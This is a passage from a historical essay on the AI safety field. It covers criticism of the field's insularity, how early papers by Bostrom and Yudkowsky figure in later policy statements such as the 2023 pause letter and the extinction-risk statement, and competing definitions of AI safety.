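Some safety researchers accept part of the criticism. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024 what mistakes their community had made. Common answers included relying too much on theoretical argument and being too insular. Krueger reported in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for avoiding the usual venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is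 a poor one because strangers are most likely to notice an assumption that colleagues share.

Others think the picture is out of date. A reader replying to Transformer pointed out that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, publish at a main conference. The programme also sponsors NeurIPS, one of the biggest of these. The reader added that the criticism of insularity applies much less to research on AI governance. On this evidence the field is less closed than it was in 2011, when the institute had no articles in established journals.

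### In current research and policy

The papers now serve mainly as background. The American Social Science Research Council lists Bostrom's 2012 article in a literature database. Roytburg and Miller's short history of AI safety begins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and goes straight to *Concrete Problems*, without mentioning Chalmers or Omohundro.

Policy documents rarely cite the papers directly. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, cited *Superintelligence* in its notes but none of the texts from 2008 to 2013. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, without references, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning in a speech to the European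 Parliament that September. According to Bareis and colleagues, the centre also helped draft a California bill that would have required safety testing and made companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it.

The sentence got its authority from its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the people who had helped to invent deep learning. A politician who trusted them did not need to know whether an argument about final goals, published in *Minds and Machines* eleven years earlier, had been peer reviewed.

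The early focus on catastrophe has also affected how people define the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note that researchers and organisations often describe AI safety in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. They prefer a simple, broader definition that includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems, such as work on biased or intrusive software. Yudkowsky's chapter would still belong to the field under this definition, but most researchers in the field would be people whose work never depended on his argument.
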